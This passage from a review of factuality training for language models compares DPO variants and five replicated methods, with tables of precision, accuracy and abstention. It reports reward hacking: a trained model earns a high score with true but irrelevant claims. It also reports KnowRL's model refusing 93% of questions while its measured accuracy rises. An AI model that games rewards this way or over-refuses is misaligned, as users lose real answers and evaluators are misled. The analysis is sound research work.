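- **FPQA:** questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics. (He won the 1921 prize.)
- **KUQA:** short questions about particular people and things connected with them.

The table gives the results for DPO in percent. "Single-fact pairs" are the team's remedy.

| Model and training | Biographies | FAVA | FPQA | KUQA | Average |
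|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B**, untrained | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 | 58.4 |
| DPO on biographies | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| DPO with single-fact pairs added | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 | 65.1 |
| **Llama-3-8B**, untrained | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
| DPO on biographies | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| DPO with single-fact pairs added | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 | 76.2 |

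On Llama-3, DPO improved both long-form tasks but cut accuracy on false premises by 27 points. The four-task average fell most with an algorithm called RSO, by 8.5 points. Llama-2 got better at handling false premises, though from a much lower starting point, so the effect on unfamiliar tasks was unpredictable. More biography pairs didn't help, and Llama-2's accuracy on KUQA fell steeply as their number rose.

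Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations. In "under-alignment", training barely changes the model's behaviour outside the training task. In "over-alignment", the model picks up an irrelevant feature of the training pairs, such as vague wording, and applies it everywhere. To distinguish them, they passed each trained model's answers back through the untrained model and counted the tokens that the two models ranked differently. On Llama-2, such tokens were almost three times as common in biographies as on FAVA, so they concluded that under-alignment was the main cause.

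That diagnosis fits FAVA, where scores barely changed, but not the false-premise questions, where a 27-point fall means the model's behaviour changed a great deal. The team also did not count tokens on that task.

The proposed remedy, APEFT, splits the training biographies into single facts and asks the model several times whether each fact is true. If its answers differ, a correct answer and an incorrect one form a preference pair. The model is then trained on about 2,000 of these pairs together with the biographies. The average gain over training on biographies alone, across both models and all five algorithms, is 4.1 points in the results table but 3.45% in the abstract.

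Llama-3 improved on false premises and short questions, but its precision on FAVA fell with all five algorithms, and after DPO its overall average was still below the untrained model's. Judging a single statement is closer to spotting a false premise than to writing a biography, so the extra pairs may have helped mainly by adding a second training task rather than by teaching a more general skill.

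### Reproducing five methods

Factuality methods are hard to compare because their developers tested them on different models, questions and metrics. Amatya and colleagues made the first independent attempt to reproduce five of them: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. They first rebuilt each method in its original setup, as far as the released code and data allowed, but could not fully reproduce any of them.

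| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography precision | 44.7% → 47.9% | 53.9% → 54.2% |
| FLAME, AlpacaEval win rate | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign retrained, change in $F1@100$ | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL's released model, accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
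| FAITH without its retrieval stage, change in precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

In a replication, FLAME outperformed the standard training pipeline by 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. Most of that advantage arose because standard DPO lowered precision by 2.3 points. The replication did not support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness, but the team had to replace the unreleased reward models and a retired judge model, and either substitution could have affected the result.

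FactAlign's released model improved on its base model by 2.7 points of $F1@100$, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The team's own retraining left out the general-purpose preference data that the original mixed in. The original paper had also found that omitting those data slightly reduced performance, so the gain seems to depend on both them and the factuality labels.

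The KnowRL result reproduced only because the metric excludes refusals. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the base model refused 10.2% and answered 9 of the other 449 correctly. The released KnowRL model refused 93.0% and answered 2 of the other 35 correctly. Reported accuracy therefore rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, even though the number of correct answers fell by seven.

FAITH never refused to answer on three of its four datasets and almost never on the fourth, although it classified 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown. This is expected given its reward formula, which gives a wrong answer and a refusal the same score.

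### The same five methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and ran the same tests on each resulting model. GPT-4o graded the short answers. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Training | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 / 15.4 / 81.2 | 41.6 / 47.6 / 10.8 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 / 85.1 | 42.4 / 46.8 / 10.8 |
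| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 / 81.3 | 43.5 / 45.4 / 11.1 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 / 82.2 | 40.3 / 47.3 / 12.4 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 / 41.4 | 23.1 / 40.1 / 36.8 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 / 0.0 | 17.0 / 80.1 / 2.9 |

No method significantly improved short-answer accuracy. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost 18 points, mostly by replacing correct answers with abstentions, while FAITH lost 25 points and gave far more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, FactGRPO instead abstained less and made more than three times as many errors as the untrained model. Accuracy alone would not show these changes because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

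The team scored long answers with VERISCORE on 490 biographies and 248 factual requests from AlpacaEval ("Alpaca-Fact"). They scored them again after a model removed claims that did not address the prompt. Each cell gives precision before this filter, then precision and $F1@K$ after it, all in percent. $K$ is 20 for biographies and 19 for Alpaca-Fact.

| Training | Biographies | Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|
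| None | 35.1 / 28.3 / 32.5 | 61.8 / 49.1 / 50.0 |
| FLAME | 33.8 / 29.4 / 32.4 | 62.1 / 50.0 / 49.2 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 / 28.4 / 32.6 | 59.8 / 48.4 / 47.8 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 / 23.7 / 29.1 | 58.2 / 47.1 / 50.0 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 / 30.1 / 34.2 | 62.4 / 47.1 / 48.9 |
| FAITH | 37.4 / 37.2 / 3.6 | 10.1 / 9.7 / 1.2 |

Only two improvements were statistically significant. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO's filtered $F1@20$ on biographies was 1.7 points above the untrained model's. Raising $K$ from 20 to 23 made that gain statistically insignificant.

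Preference optimisation contributed very little to these results. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already brought FactGRPO to 23.6% on TruthfulQA and FAITH to 16.5%. Preference optimisation then changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points and long-answer scores by less than three. Amatya and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning fixes the format and length of the answers, which leaves the next step little room to change what the metrics measure. The results differed little between DPO-style training on fixed data and reinforcement learning.

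The rewards were often poor measures of accuracy. The team scored each model's answers with the other methods' rewards and found that FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers higher than the others mainly because all the others failed its format check.

FactGRPO's reward also gives credit for true claims that don't answer the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named three others. The reply scored 0.93 on the reward's precision term. The model came from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake. A second run with the full reward behaved almost identically, because the relevance term added only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

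Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, but this was the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers, which ranged from 36% to 46%. The filter lowered FactGRPO's precision by 4 points on biographies and 15 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with 7 and 13 for the untrained model. The reward has a loophole, but the evidence that training made the model use it more often is mixed.

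The common benchmark is a fairer test of some methods than of others. It covers one model with 8 billion parameters and one run per method, and it trained only adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model. Larger models, repeated runs or full training could give different results. Two methods also departed from their original designs in ways that matter:

- **FactGRPO** got 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number. The result shows how little that much training achieves and doesn't refute the published gains. *Only Say What You Know*, however, also found almost no gain in precision from the same reward on the same model.
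- **FLAME** is meant to fine-tune a model on its own answers to factual questions. The common benchmark used answers from Llama-2-70B, which may contain facts that the 8B model never learned.

### How much the measurements vary

Changes to the scoring often moved the results more than the training methods did.

| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact |
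| Check biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results | Precision falls by about 20 points, and the ranking changes |
| Grade short answers with gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades change |
| Set $K$ from a different group of models | $F1@K$ moves by more than 10 points |

These figures exclude FAITH's very short answers in the first two rows.

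The study's finding that no method clearly helped depends partly on its use of web search as evidence. FactGRPO's unfiltered precision on biographies was slightly below the untrained model's with web search but significantly above it with Wikipedia. Neither source is complete, and Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. Changing the judge mattered less, since FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the untrained model on TruthfulQA.

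Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed, VERISCORE was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it probably underestimates precision. The relevance filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but 55% of those it removed, so its measured effect on precision is an upper limit. Two passes of the scorer over the same answer produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

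### Implications for separate objectives

Adding more scores to a reward did not prevent these failures. FactGRPO and KnowRL both add up several scores, and a single score can dominate the total. The irrelevant answer about garden designers earned 0.93 with no relevance bonus. An answer about Suarez with 16 of 20 claims supported would earn 0.76 for precision and 0.10 for relevance, or 0.86 in total. Training would favour the irrelevant answer unless the relevance bonus were larger than about 0.17.

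A separate requirement for relevance would reject that answer whatever its precision, and a checklist of facts about Suarez would give it no credit for coverage. But Amatya and colleagues did not test MODPO, MOPO or the checklist-based reward of *From Refuse to Richness*. MODPO also optimises a weighted sum, so it would have the same weakness if the relevance weight were too small. A MOPO-style floor would apply to average relevance, so a few irrelevant answers could still pass. Both methods would also depend on a relevance detector, and the one in this study was wrong about nearly half of the claims it removed.

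A fair comparison would train the same supervised model on the same data with merged and with separate objectives. It would also need several runs of each, because many reported differences between ways of combining objectives are smaller than the changes caused by a new judge or a different source of evidence. MGDA-Decoupled's small lead over equal weights is one example. Amatya and colleagues recommend that future tests report relevance, the number of claims and the abstention rate alongside accuracy. Readers could then tell whether a method had reduced false claims or had only made the model say less.
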